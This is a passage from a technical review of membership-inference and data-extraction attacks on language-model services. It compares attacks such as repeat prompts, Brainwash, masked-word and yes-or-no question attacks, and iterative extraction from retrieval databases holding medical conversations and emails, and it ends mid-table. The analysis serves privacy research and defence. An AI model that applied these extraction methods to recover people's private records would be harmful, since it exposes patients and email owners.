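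Near-copies also make it harder to define a member. In another experiment, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 damaged copies of a short text, each with about half of its tokens replaced at random. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to reproduce the original exactly, although no copy contained a long intact stretch. Similarly, a clinic might remove a patient's original message from its collection but keep a lightly edited version. By a strict definition, the message is no longer a member, but a repeat attack could still succeed, and the patient would have good reason to complain.

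Tests for training data have a related problem, because a model may know a subject without having seen a particular text about it. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, the researchers gave models the first half of a text, drew 50 or 100 continuations, and measured how much of the real second half the continuations covered. They favoured keeping the best match because they considered a model unlikely to reproduce a text it never saw. However, a model can reproduce an unseen text that follows a template, like the surname paragraph.

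With GPT-4o, this test had an AUROC of 0.83 when the members were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members were written after March 2024. The AUROC fell to 0.55 on a harder dataset, in which the members and non-members were old and new versions of the same articles. Much of the original success may therefore have come from differences in subject matter. GPT-4o's training data ended in late 2023, so it would struggle to continue an article about a later event, whether or not it had memorised the older articles.

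The harder dataset may also be too hard, because a new version of an article can keep many sentences from the old one, and the model may reproduce those shared sentences for both versions. The older LLaMA-65B model had an AUROC of 0.64 on both datasets, so the choice of articles does not affect every model in the same way.

In a repeat attack, recall from training can hide the effect of the context. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model on 2,000 examples from DBPedia, a collection of short encyclopedia entries, and then tested for entries in its prompt. The accuracy of their Brainwash attack, which repeats wrong labels, fell from 0.934 to 0.782 because the model had also become confident about entries that were not in the prompt. The repeat attack should suffer in a similar way, because if a model can complete every record from memory, completing one is weak evidence that the record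 is in its context.

### Running the model without the record

The best way to separate these explanations is to send the same prefix to the same model without the record in its context. If the completion is just as close to the record, the match did not come from the context. If the match disappears, it probably did.

What else the researcher removes affects what they can conclude:

| What the context contains | Where a close completion could come from |
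|---|---|
| The private collection, including the record | The record, other private records, training or guessing |
| The private collection without the record | Other private records, training or guessing |
| No private text | Training or guessing |

Comparing the top two rows shows what this record contributed, and comparing the bottom two shows what the rest of the collection contributed, such as the standard paragraph in the hospital's letters. If a system searches for records or draws them at random, the researcher should also check that the record was included in the context.

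Nguyen and colleagues ran a version of this control with all the retrieved documents removed. Their questions included a short summary of the target document, so the model might have given matching answers from the summary alone. With the documents available, the AUROC on their three collections was 0.935, 0.936 and 0.801. Without them it was 0.493, 0.524 and 0.483, about what guessing would give. The summary, the model's training and its general knowledge were therefore not enough for the attack to work. Because the control removed every document, it does not show how much retrieved documents other than the target contributed.

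Separating recall from guessing requires comparing the model with one that never trained on the text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues used two such models, GPT-2-XL and one they trained on a separate set of web pages. If these models also completed a sequence, it was probably predictable. If a record was written after the model's training ended and isn't based on older text, the model can only guess at it.

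A researcher who controls the service can also change a detail in the stored record, such as how much the patient drinks, from 9 units a day to 6, and send the same prefix again. A model that is copying should now write 6, while one that is recalling the original should still write 9. A model that is guessing might write either by luck, so the researcher would need to repeat the test with many records and numbers.

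The main control, which compares completions made with and without the record, also needs repeated runs if the service samples its words at random. One close completion with the record and one poor completion without it could be chance. Twenty of each would show whether the record makes a consistent difference.

The difference between the two scores is often more informative than either score alone. Suppose a letter made up mostly of standard phrases scores 0.95 with the record in the context and 0.93 without it, while an unusual letter scores 0.86 with the record and 0.40 without. A threshold of 0.9 would flag the standard letter and miss the unusual one, even though the record raised the unusual letter's score by 0.46 and the standard letter's by only 0.02. The control compares only text, so it cannot detect a record that changes the model's behaviour without changing the wording of the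 completions.

An outside attacker can't remove a record from the clinic's collection, but if they know which commercial model the clinic uses, they may be able to approximate the control by sending the prefix to that model without the clinic's prompt. A poor completion there and a close one from the clinic's tool would suggest that the clinic's context supplied the text, but wouldn't show whether it came from the target record or a similar one. The comparison could also mislead if the clinic's instructions change how the model continues a text, or if the attacker is wrong about which model the clinic uses.

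## How well the attack works on prompts that do not change

Some services send the same demonstrations with every request. A company that uses a language model to write marketing copy might keep a few good examples for months, and people who build custom chatbots often do the same. If the target record is in such a prompt, it is there for every query, so the attack doesn't depend on a search or a random draw to put it into the context. Wen and colleagues used this setting in the first experiments to measure the repeat attack.

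### The experiments

The tests covered four models: GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019; LLaMA and Vicuna, open models with seven billion parameters each; and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The records came from three public text classification datasets. AGNews has news stories on four topics, TREC has questions with six types of answer, and DBPedia has encyclopedia entries in 14 categories.

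Wen and colleagues ran 500 trials per setting, each with a new prompt built from randomly chosen records, because a single prompt contains too few records to give a reliable result. Each trial gave two verdicts, so each setting had 1,000. With that many, chance typically shifts the measured advantage by about 0.03 or less.

The records are much shorter than a patient's letter. One of the TREC questions, "When was Ozzy Osbourne born?", has only two words left after the attacker supplies the first three. These experiments therefore can't show how much of a hundred-word text a model would copy.

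### Results with one demonstration

Wen and colleagues compared the repeat attack with three others:

- **GAP** asks the model to classify the target text and declares it a member if the model gets the label right.
- **Inquiry** asks the model whether it has seen the text before and takes its answer as the verdict.
- **Brainwash** counts how often the attacker has to repeat a wrong label before the model accepts it. The attacker averages the count over several wrong labels and usually sets the threshold at three or four rounds. Wen and colleagues found that the model's confidence in the right label fell more slowly for members.

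The paper's most prominent result is an advantage of over 95% against LLaMA on AGNews and DBPedia, which means that more than 97.5% of the verdicts were right. Brainwash achieved this result. The introduction also reports an advantage of over 60% against GPT-3.5 on TREC, which apparently came from Brainwash too.

Wen and colleagues show most of the repeat attack's results in graphs, but they give one exact figure. In one setting with a single demonstration, the repeat attack had an advantage of 73.0% (86.5% of verdicts right), compared with 67.8% for Brainwash. The repeat attack did better than Brainwash in most of the tests on GPT2-XL and GPT-3.5, while LLaMA and Vicuna were more vulnerable to Brainwash. They leave it to others to explain this difference.

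The two simpler attacks were less reliable. GAP reached 54.4% on GPT2-XL with DBPedia and did worse everywhere else. Inquiry reached 75.0% on LLaMA with AGNews. On GPT-3.5, both were close to guessing. GAP fails on capable models because they classify most texts correctly whether or not the texts are in the prompt.

For a service like the clinic's question-answering tool, the repeat attack's results matter more than Brainwash's, because the tool writes free text and has no short label for a Brainwash attacker to overturn.

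An attacker who can run both attacks can combine them. Wen and colleagues trained a small neural network on two numbers for each record, the similarity score from the repeat attack and the average number of rounds from Brainwash. The network needed only 100 training examples. This hybrid attack reached an advantage of 81.2% in the setting where the separate attacks reached 73.0% and 67.8%, so the two attacks must make some of their mistakes on different records.

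The hybrid gained mainly from the repeat attack at high false-positive rates, but relied on Brainwash at low ones. An attacker who must keep false alarms rare may therefore get less from the repeat attack than its average advantage suggests.

All these tests used equal numbers of members and non-members, but someone attacking a fixed prompt faces far more non-members than members. Suppose the clinic picked four of its 2,600 consultations and used them for every visitor. An attacker who knows only that a patient's consultation is one of the 2,600 should start with a probability of 1 in 650 that it is in the prompt. An attack with an advantage of 0.73 might flag 83% of members and 10% of non-members. A flag would then raise the probability to only about 1.3%.

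Joo and colleagues tried to make their test of the repeat attack more realistic by using four non-members for every member. But they reported the AUROC, which compares one member with one non-member at a time, so the ratio should affect the score only by chance.

### More demonstrations

Developers usually include several demonstrations, so Wen and colleagues varied the number from one to six, using TREC. The repeat attack and Brainwash worked best with one demonstration and weakened as the number grew. GAP and Inquiry showed no clear trend.

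Adding demonstrations to the prompt gives the first record more competition and moves it further from the attacker's query, which comes at the end. The last record also faces more competition but stays next to the query. Wen and colleagues found that the attacks weakened for both records but more steeply for the first, which suggests that competition and distance both matter.

They then kept the number of records at six and attacked each position in turn. Records in the middle were sometimes the hardest to detect. On GPT-3.5, the advantage was 27.6% for the first record and 21.6% for the third, though they don't say in their discussion which attack produced these figures. For Brainwash on LLaMA, the last record was the easiest to detect, followed by the first, and the third was the hardest.

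Wen and colleagues connect this to earlier research in which models made better use of the beginning and end of a long input than of its middle. They suggest that developers could put their most sensitive demonstrations in the middle, but warn that this might make them less useful. The evidence for this advice is thin, because a gap of six percentage points between two positions could easily be chance with 500 trials each. Six TREC questions also make a very short prompt, so findings about long inputs may not apply. Even if the effect is real, an advantage of 21.6% still leaves the middle record exposed.

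A longer prompt can expose more people even when the risk to each record is lower, because it contains more people's records. Suppose an attack flags 5% of non-members whatever the prompt's length, but flags 65% of members when the prompt has one demonstration and 30% when it has six. An attacker who tests everyone in the prompt correctly identifies an average of 0.65 people with one demonstration and 1.8 with six.

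Adding demonstrations may also protect less as models get better at handling long prompts. Wen and colleagues ran Brainwash on the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 with up to 16 TREC questions in the prompt. With all 16, the attack's advantage was still 0.582 for the last question and 0.456 for the first. They concluded that this version was more vulnerable than the June 2023 one when the prompt had many demonstrations, perhaps because it retained long contexts better. They did not report the same test for the repeat attack.

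### Newer versions of GPT-3.5

Wen and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released between March 2023 and January 2024 to check whether updates made the model safer. With one TREC question in the prompt, Brainwash and Inquiry became weaker on the newer versions, then recovered somewhat on the last. GAP barely changed, and the repeat attack became stronger on the more recent versions.

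The pattern was similar with six demonstrations. The oldest version was the most vulnerable to Brainwash and Inquiry, but the repeat attack did much worse on it than on later versions. This held whether the target was the first or last record in the prompt. On DBPedia, where Wen and colleagues could test only three versions because OpenAI had withdrawn some, no version was consistently the safest.

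OpenAI does not publish enough about the updates to explain these changes. The newer versions may have been better at completing a sentence when the attacker asked them to, where an older version might have replied to the sentence or gone off topic. Wen and colleagues suggest that protecting a model against one attack can make it more vulnerable to another. A developer who tested a prompt on one version therefore couldn't assume the result would hold after an update, even if the update made the model refuse direct questions more often.

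### Comparing several openings

A high similarity score may only mean that a text is easy to guess. The Neighborhood Deviation Attack (2025) tries to correct for this. The attacker takes roughly the first fifth of the target text and makes about five variants of it, each with one word replaced by a synonym. They send the original opening and the variants to the model and score each completion against the real text. A small neural network then uses the differences between the original's scores and the variants' scores to classify the text as a member or non-member.

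An outsider can't run the model without the record, so the variants serve as a rough substitute. If the model is guessing, replacing a word should affect the completion much as it would for other ordinary text, but if it is copying, the exact opening may produce a much closer match than the variants do. The comparison is imperfect because a model with the record in its context may also copy it after a slightly altered opening.

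In tests on GPT2-XL and two LLaMA models, with the three collections that Wen and colleagues used, this attack was more consistent than the repeat attack, although the repeat attack was sometimes slightly better. It needs about six queries per record instead of one. On news stories, it lost more than half its advantage when the opening grew from a tenth of the text to half, probably because a longer opening makes the rest easier to guess.

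### Viewing histories in recommendation prompts

The most recent tests on fixed prompts concern recommendations. A film service might give a language model a few users' viewing histories, each paired with a list of recommended films, and ask it to recommend films to a new user. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Learning Recommendation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could tell whose histories were in such a prompt.

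In the Memorization attack, the attacker sends a user's viewing history, asks for ten recommendations, and counts how many are on the list that the service would have paired with that history. If the count is high enough, the attacker concludes that the user is a member. The best thresholds were between about six and ten films. This is close to a repeat attack in which the history is the prefix and the recommendations are the completion. The attack would be hard to block because the service is meant to answer requests for recommendations. But the attacker needs to know both the history and the earlier recommendations, which probably limits the attack to someone with access to the user's account.

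He and colleagues tested the attack on six open models with records of films, books and beauty products. On films, the advantage was at least 82% for every model. They also report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged people who are members with the share of members who are flagged. A perfect attack scores 1, and flagging everyone in a balanced test scores 0.67.

| Model | Films | Books | Beauty products |
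|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.843 |
| Llama 4 (109B) | 0.975 | 0.921 | 0.511 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.793 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.857 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 0.942 | 0.696 | 0.769 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.927 |

These are the best results for each model and collection across several prompt designs, so an attacker who didn't know the best settings would probably do somewhat worse. Each test used 100 members and 100 non-members. He and colleagues suggest that the newer models, GPT-OSS and Llama 4, are more vulnerable than the older ones. The scores for this attack don't support that as a general rule, since Llama 4 leaked less than Llama 3 on all three collections.

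The films, books and products come from well-known public datasets, so He and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised them in training. They gave three of the models all but the last item in each user's film history and asked for the missing one. The models got it right at most 0.22% of the time. He and colleagues generated the recommendation lists for the experiment with a separate program, so the lists are even less likely to have come from training. The models almost certainly copied them from the prompt.

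A different attack, which measured how similar in meaning the recommended items were to the user's history, worked poorly. On films, its F1 score was only 0.21 with the larger GPT-OSS model. The model was repeating particular titles, which did not have to resemble the ones the user had watched. Comparing the output with the text the model might have copied was much more informative than checking whether it was on a related subject.

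Unlike the attacks on TREC questions, the Memorization attack stayed about equally effective as the number of demonstrations rose from one to ten. This may be because the attacker's query was longer. A whole viewing history matches one record in the prompt, while three words such as "What is a" could match several. If so, adding demonstrations would do little to stop an attacker who sends a long, distinctive prefix.

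He and colleagues also found that asking directly could still work. On books, a version of Inquiry, which asks directly, had an advantage of at least 78% against both GPT-OSS models, so an attacker may not need a subtler method against models like these. Wen and colleagues, however, had found Inquiry nearly useless against GPT-3.5.

He and colleagues tested Llama 4, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, all released in 2025, but no closed commercial models. There appear to be no published tests of the original repeat attack on a fixed prompt with any model released in 2025 or 2026. Older results are a poor guide to how these models would respond. Better use of long contexts should make copying easier, but training a model to keep its instructions private could make it harder. Successive versions of GPT-3.5 became more vulnerable to some attacks and less vulnerable to others.

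## Testing whether a document sits in a searchable database

A fixed prompt contains the target record for every query or for none. But when a service searches a collection for each request, the records the model receives depend on what the attacker writes. A repeat attack then succeeds only if the prefix retrieves the record and the model copies it.

Suppose the attacker's query retrieves a member's record with probability $r$, and the attack flags retrieved records at a rate $t$. A member's record that the search misses looks like any non-member, so the attack flags it at the false-positive rate $f$. The true-positive rate and the advantage are then

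$$\text{TPR} = r\,t + (1-r)\,f, \qquad \text{Adv} = \text{TPR} - f = r\,(t - f).$$

The advantage can't exceed $r$, however well the model copies. If the clinic draws its demonstrations at random, $r$ is about 1/650, so even a model that copies perfectly gives an advantage of about 0.0015. Searching by meaning removes most of this limit. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how often the queries of four attacks retrieved their target from three collections of scientific and medical documents, and the lowest rate was 92.9%.

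Retrieval is harder when the records resemble one another. Liu, Zhang and Long found a 62% retrieval rate for half of a patient–doctor conversation, which caps the advantage at about 0.62. They suggest that many of the dialogues were too similar for the search to distinguish.

A retrieved record appears in the prompt with only a few others and close to the attacker's words. Wen and colleagues found that both conditions helped the attacker in fixed prompts. The number of other documents may still matter. Naseh and colleagues found that attacks generally weakened as the system retrieved more documents per query, while Nguyen and colleagues found that their own attack worked almost equally well with three documents and with twenty.

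Searching also makes some non-members look more like members. When the target is missing, the system still fetches the closest documents it has, and these may contain the same facts. Naseh and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between non-members and the documents retrieved in their place. Above about 0.9, closer matches tended to have higher membership scores. *DCMI* (2025) treats these other documents as interference and tries to cancel their effect by comparing the system's responses to a text and to a slightly altered copy.

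### Submitting part of a document

*Generating Is Believing* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces S²MIA, the closest relative of the repeat attack for searchable collections. The attacker splits the target document into two parts and submits the first, with an instruction to respond using "the most relevant and matching text in the prompt". The attacker then calculates two numbers from the reply.

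One is its similarity to the target, which Li and colleagues measure with BLEU, a score for machine translation that counts shared words and short phrases. The other is the reply's perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model was while writing it. For a reply of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

The perplexity is 2 if the model gave every token it wrote a probability of 0.5, and 20 if it gave every token 0.05. A model that is copying from a document in its context should give each word a fairly high probability, which keeps the perplexity low. The attacker therefore concludes that the target is in the database if the similarity is above one threshold and the perplexity is below another. In a second version of the attack, a small classifier decides based on both numbers.

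Li and colleagues tested S²MIA on questions and answers from two public collections, with GPT-3.5 and four open models. They submitted each question and treated its answer as the missing part. This differs from a repeat attack because a model that already knows the answer can score well without copying anything.

The threshold version of S²MIA had an AUROC between 0.765 and 0.892. Four of the five rival attacks were designed for training data and did little better than guessing. The fifth, from *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024), just asks the system whether the text appears in its context. It reached 0.761 to 0.854 and slightly beat the threshold version of S²MIA in two of the ten settings.

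S²MIA also depends heavily on perplexity, which an attacker can't calculate if the service returns only text. Without perplexity, the thresholds reached only 0.751 in the setting where they had reached 0.892. Also replacing BLEU with the cosine similarity that the repeat attack uses lowered this to 0.704.

### Many prefixes instead of one long completion

Kulkarni and colleagues designed two attacks that avoid the long, conspicuous replies the repeat attack needs. Both send many prefixes of the same text and ask for a very short reply each time. Each record in the database contains a text, a question about it and the answer, and the service searches for similar texts to use as demonstrations.

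The reference-model attack estimates how probable the service's model finds the target text:

1. The attacker cuts the text after its first word, its second word and so on. They send each prefix to the service and ask for one more token.
2. They compare each predicted word with the true next word, using the dot product of the two embeddings.
3. They do the same with a small model on their own computer, which searches a collection made from the texts they want to test. On this model, they can also read the log probability of each true next word.
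4. They fit a regression that predicts the log probability from the similarity, using the five nearest examples.
5. They apply the regression to the similarities from the service and average the results to get a membership score.

The attacker also sends the complete text with its question and includes the answer in the average. The attack works only if the service passes on the user's words without checking their format.

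The other attack uses only the model's answers. Suppose the clinic's collection contains the message about a fluttering feeling in the upper right back, and the attacker sends just those words with the question "What did the ultrasound show?" A model with the message can answer, while one without it may well reply that it doesn't know. If the attacker sends nearly the whole message, both models can answer, so the reply reveals little.

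The score therefore gives short prefixes more weight. If $P_i$ is the reply to a prefix of $i$ words, $a$ is the true answer and $f$ is the similarity of the two, the score is

$$\ell = \sum_i \frac{1}{i}\, f(P_i, a).$$

For a text of 100 words, the first ten prefixes carry about 56% of the total weight. But very short prefixes are the least likely to retrieve the record. "I have a" could match hundreds of patients, so the weighting should work best for texts with a distinctive opening.

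Kulkarni and colleagues tested these attacks on two small models, Gemma-1.1-2B and Pythia-1.4B, with one retrieved demonstration per query. Another model produced the paraphrases for the main experiments by swapping in synonyms and switching between active and passive voice. These are the AUROCs on NewsQA, a collection of CNN articles with questions:

| Attack | Gemma-2B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
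| Repeat | 0.619 | 0.552 |
| Brainwash (repeated wrong answers) | 0.743 | 0.517 |
| Probabilities of the true answer's tokens | 0.880 | 0.861 |
| Answers only, all prefixes | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| Reference model, all prefixes | 0.893 | 0.847 |

On Pythia, the Repeat attack performed close to chance, while both new attacks did about as well as one that reads the service's own probabilities. The new attacks need many queries, about 400 for a 400-word article. The reference-model attack performed almost as well when it used only the first tenth of the prefixes, with an AUROC of 0.886 on Gemma.

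The results at low false-positive rates are less stable. Kulkarni and colleagues report the reference-model attack on NewsQA and Gemma twice, apparently with the same settings. The AUROC is 0.893 in one place and 0.862 in the other, and the true-positive rate at 1% false positives is 16.6% in one and 41.1% in the other. NewsQA supplied only 574 test records, so a 1% false-positive rate means wrongly flagging about six non-members.

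On SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages, Repeat did better at the strict threshold of 1% false positives. With Pythia, it identified 34.6% of members, compared with 18.1% for the reference-model attack with all prefixes. With Gemma, the two were nearly equal, at 12.5% for Repeat and 12.3% for the reference-model attack. The reference-model attack still had the higher AUROC on both models, by at least 0.15.

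Repeat's results on Pythia suggest that it either works very well on a record or hardly at all. Allowing ten times as many false positives raised its true-positive rate only from 34.6% to 49.4%. This may be because the model copied some passages almost perfectly, while its completions for the rest looked much like those for non-members. An attacker who needs to be sure about a few records might prefer Repeat to a test that does better on average.

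### Exact wording and larger models

Kulkarni and colleagues then gave the attacker the exact text, which made a large difference to Repeat:

| Collection and model | AUROC, paraphrase | AUROC, exact text | Members found at 1% false positives, paraphrase | Members found at 1% false positives, exact text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA, Pythia | 0.552 | 0.979 | 5.0% | 92.5% |
| NewsQA, Gemma | 0.619 | 0.797 | 6.6% | 6.0% |
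| SQuAD, Pythia | 0.722 | 0.832 | 34.6% | 61.6% |
| SQuAD, Gemma | 0.673 | 0.761 | 12.5% | 11.4% |

On news articles with Pythia, the Repeat attack went from nearly useless to nearly perfect, while the reference-model attack rose only from 0.847 to 0.891. A test that uses only paraphrases could therefore make a service look safe from Repeat even though a patient with a copy of their own message could easily detect that it is in the database.

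Exact wording also raised Repeat's AUROC on Gemma, but it did not increase the number of members found at a 1% false positive rate. The two models differ in training as well as size. This version of Gemma was trained to follow instructions, while Pythia was trained only to predict the next token, which is the task Repeat relies on. Gemma may therefore have answered or reworded the text more often instead of copying it.

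Most of the attacks worked less well on a larger model, Gemma-7B. With paraphrased texts, Repeat's AUROC was between 0.541 and 0.572 on the three collections, and it found at most 2.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The answers-only attack with all prefixes also fell, to 0.573 or less, but the reference-model attack stayed between 0.876 and 0.900. Kulkarni and colleagues don't explain the drop. These results are weak evidence that larger models are safer, because the study tested only one larger model, didn't try Repeat on it with exact text, and used a model that is small by current standards. Far larger models readily copied viewing histories from a fixed prompt in tests by He and colleagues.

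### Asking for particular facts

As the section on similarity scores showed, a free completion can resemble a document without containing any of its details. In other attacks on searchable collections, the attacker asks for details directly, so a reply that is only on the right subject receives little or no credit.

Liu, Zhang and Long hide some words of the document and ask the system to fill them in. They reason that a good query must retrieve the document, avoid revealing the information it tests for, and be hard to answer without the document. In tests on patient–doctor conversations, sending the text with only five to twenty gaps retrieved the target 87% of the time, compared with 62% when the query was half a conversation.

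To make the gaps hard to guess, the attack divides the document into equal parts and hides the word in each part that GPT-2 XL ranks lowest among its predictions. For example, if the text reads "I would advise you to visit a" and GPT-2 XL ranks "doctor" first and "medical" second, the true word, "dentist", might have a rank of 3. The attack avoids gaps next to each other, which confuse the model about which word belongs where. If a hidden word is misspelled, the attack also accepts the correct spelling, because models tend to fix errors as they fill in gaps.

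The attacker concludes that the document is in the database if the system correctly fills in more than a set share of the gaps, usually about half. With GPT-4o-mini, this test had an AUROC of 0.88 on the medical conversations, 0.86 on web search questions and 0.90 on Wikipedia articles. S²MIA scored 0.57, 0.69 and 0.68 on the same datasets, even with access to perplexity. Choosing the gaps at random lowered the mask attack's scores to between 0.68 and 0.75. Much of the attack's strength therefore comes from masking words that the model can't predict.

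Queries with gaps look unnatural, though. Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4o classify queries as either natural or attempts to probe the context. It caught 93% of the queries with gaps, but about 1% of those from their own attack, which uses ordinary questions.

A language model writes 30 yes-or-no questions that should be hard to answer correctly without the document. Each query begins with a short summary of the document's subject to help the search find the document. For a paper on a sensor for spherical robots, one query mentions the sensor and then asks whether these robots typically have a sealed outer shell. A second model reads the document and supplies the correct answers.

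If $g_i$ is the correct answer to question $i$ and $r_i$ is the system's reply, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{1}[r_i = g_i] - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[r_i = \text{"I don't know"}]\Big),$$

where each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The penalty $\lambda$ makes "I don't know" count for less than a wrong answer, because Naseh and colleagues consider it stronger evidence that the document is missing.

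Across three collections and four models, this attack had an AUROC between 0.927 and 0.995, compared with 0.710 to 0.909 for the mask attack and 0.680 to 0.825 for a text-only version of S²MIA. It cost less than two cents per document. However, at a 1% false positive rate, the mask attack found more members in two of the three collections when the system ran on Llama 3.1. Llama could answer many of the questions without any document, which raised the scores of non-members.

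An attacker with an accurate paraphrase should still be able to write suitable questions, because the questions depend on the document's facts, not its wording. But a text of two or three lines does not contain enough facts for 30 questions, so the attack would work poorly on a short message to a doctor. Even so, it has become a standard test for searchable collections, and *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (2026) uses it to evaluate a differentially private system.

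Guan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *E-MIA*, extend the idea to a 28-question exam of true-or-false, multiple-choice and fill-in-the-gap questions. An exact number is harder to guess than a yes-or-no answer. The exam's AUROC was at least 0.98 in all 12 combinations of model and collection. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the exam found at least 82% of members, while the yes-or-no questions never found more than 51%.

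### Getting more from each question

Nguyen and colleagues reduce the queries to five by asking open questions, such as what technique a paper proposes and what evidence it gives. They split each reply into sentences and use a second model to judge whether each sentence follows logically from the document. A reply earns a point if at least one sentence follows from the document and loses a point if it says the system doesn't know. The score is the average over the five replies.

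They justify counting successes with a standard statistical argument. Suppose a reply contains a supported sentence with probability $p_1$ for members and $p_0$ for non-members. If the replies are independent, each success multiplies the odds of membership by $p_1/p_0$, and each failure multiplies them by $(1-p_1)/(1-p_0)$.

If $p_1$ is 0.8 and $p_0$ is 0.2, each success multiplies the odds by 4 and each failure divides them by 4, so four successes out of five multiply them by 64. When $p_1$ is larger than $p_0$, more successes out of a fixed number of replies always mean higher odds, so a threshold on the number of successes is the best possible use of these results. This assumes the replies are independent, which is doubtful because all five queries begin with the same summary. If that summary fails to retrieve the document, most of the replies are likely to fail.

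The questions have to be specific to the document. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced them with general questions on the same subject, the AUROC fell by 0.11 to 0.21.

In Nguyen and colleagues' main comparison, the entailment attack reached an AUROC of 0.991 on a collection of scientific papers with Microsoft's Phi-4 model, while the yes-or-no attack reached 0.915. The entailment attack had the highest AUROC in 11 of 12 settings. The exception was a collection of COVID-19 papers with Llama 3.1, where it scored 0.801 and the yes-or-no attack scored 0.847. But Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack five questions, and Naseh and colleagues designed the yes-or-no attack for 30. With all 30, Naseh and colleagues had reported 0.995 on the same collection and model. The comparison therefore shows that entailment makes better use of a few queries, but not that it detects members better when many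 are allowed.

Results for the same attack also vary widely between papers. These are the AUROCs that three groups report for a collection of medical documents, NFCorpus, with Gemma 2 (2B):

| Attack | Naseh and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| S²MIA | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.674 |
| Masked words | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.522 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.984 | 0.926 | 0.627 |

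The smaller number of questions probably explains much of the last row. The groups also used different search models, and Naseh and colleagues' system reworded each query before searching. For the mask attack, Nguyen and colleagues used the target system's own model to do the masking, while Naseh and colleagues used a separate small model. Choices like these can reduce a moderately successful attack to one that barely beats guessing, so an older attack's low score in a paper introducing a new attack is weak evidence that a system is safe from the older attack.

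## Recovering text the attacker does not have

A membership test only covers documents the attacker already holds. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, point out that this limits the harm, whereas extraction can reveal documents the attacker did not know existed.

### From one passage to the next

When a service searches a collection, a fragment such as "a fluttering feeling in my upper right back" both retrieves the patient's message and prompts the model to continue it. The attacker can then use the recovered text as the next prefix. Services usually cut long documents into chunks before storing them, often with overlap, so the end of one chunk is a good query for the next. An attacker could work through a long case file this way. If the service stores each record whole, the recovered text leads to similar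 records instead, such as other patients' messages about palpitations. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes attacks that reuse recovered text as feedback-driven. The review *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who starts with general questions about a condition and narrows them down to specific patients.

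Most published extraction attacks combine words that steer the search with an explicit instruction to reproduce whatever it finds, rather than relying on the model to continue a text. This works best on models trained to follow instructions. *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared four models before and after such training and found that it raised the overlap between output and retrieved text by an average of 66 points out of 100. In Kulkarni and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the repeat attack with exact text worked best on Pythia, which had no such training. High extraction rates for explicit requests therefore don't show that a plain repeat attack would recover as much.

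### The first measurements on searchable collections

Most later work on these systems builds on the measurements that Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made in *The Good and The Bad*. They used one collection of about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron and another of 200,000 conversations between patients and doctors from the HealthCareMagic website. The attacker could only send queries and read replies, and each query retrieved two records.

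In the untargeted attack, the attacker wanted as many records as possible and steered the search with random passages from the web. In the targeted attack, they wanted particular information. For the emails, they used phrases that often come before a phone number or an address, and for the conversations they named diseases. Zeng and colleagues counted an exact match when the output contained at least 20 tokens copied directly from the collection. These are the results for GPT-3.5, with 250 queries in each row:

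| Collection and attack | Different records retrieved | Queries that gave an exact match | Different exact excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, untargeted | 452 | 116 | 112 or 122 |
| Emails, targeted | 322 | 129 | 106 |
| Medical, untargeted | 331 | 115 | 106 |
| Medical, targeted | 445 | 183 | 195 |

The number of excerpts in the first row differs between the paper's text and its table. By the looser standard of a ROUGE-L score above 0.5, 121 of the untargeted email queries produced a total of 208 different outputs that closely resembled stored emails.

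Twenty tokens are about 15 words, which a standard email footer could supply, so not every exact match exposed something private. The targeted attacks are more worrying, because Zeng and colleagues also counted the items the attacker was looking for. With GPT-3.5, the attacks recovered 205 pieces of personal information from the emails and 148 records of patients with the named diseases.

Nearly half of the untargeted email queries worked, but the 208 outputs correspond to only about 0.04% of the emails. For a person whose email is in such a collection, someone who knows enough to search for them is a much greater risk than 250 random queries.

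Zeng and colleagues also tried leaving out the instruction to repeat the context. On the medical conversations, 46 of 250 queries still produced an exact match, compared with 127 with the instruction included. The system therefore sometimes copied patients' conversations in reply to an ordinary request for information about a disease.

### How much of a collection an attacker can reach

Later attacks choose each query using the text that earlier queries recovered. Qi and colleagues tried this on customised versions of ChatGPT in early 2024, using 100 queries that the chatbots had written themselves. They recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book (about 32,000 words), but only 3% of a 1,569,000-word collection of Wikipedia articles (about 47,000 words). A percentage therefore means little without the size of the collection and the number of queries.

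*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks under the same conditions, with 200 queries each. The attacker didn't know how the system worked but could guess its general subject. Each query returned five records, so a perfect attack would recover 1,000 different ones. The scores below, for two of the attacks, are percentages of that maximum. One attack, from *Pirates of the RAG* (2024), explores the collection with keywords and favours those likely to lead to new material. The other, RAG-Thief, builds new queries by continuing the text it has already recovered, so it is more similar to the repeat attack.

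| Model | Emails, keywords | Emails, continuation | Medical documents, keywords | Medical documents, continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
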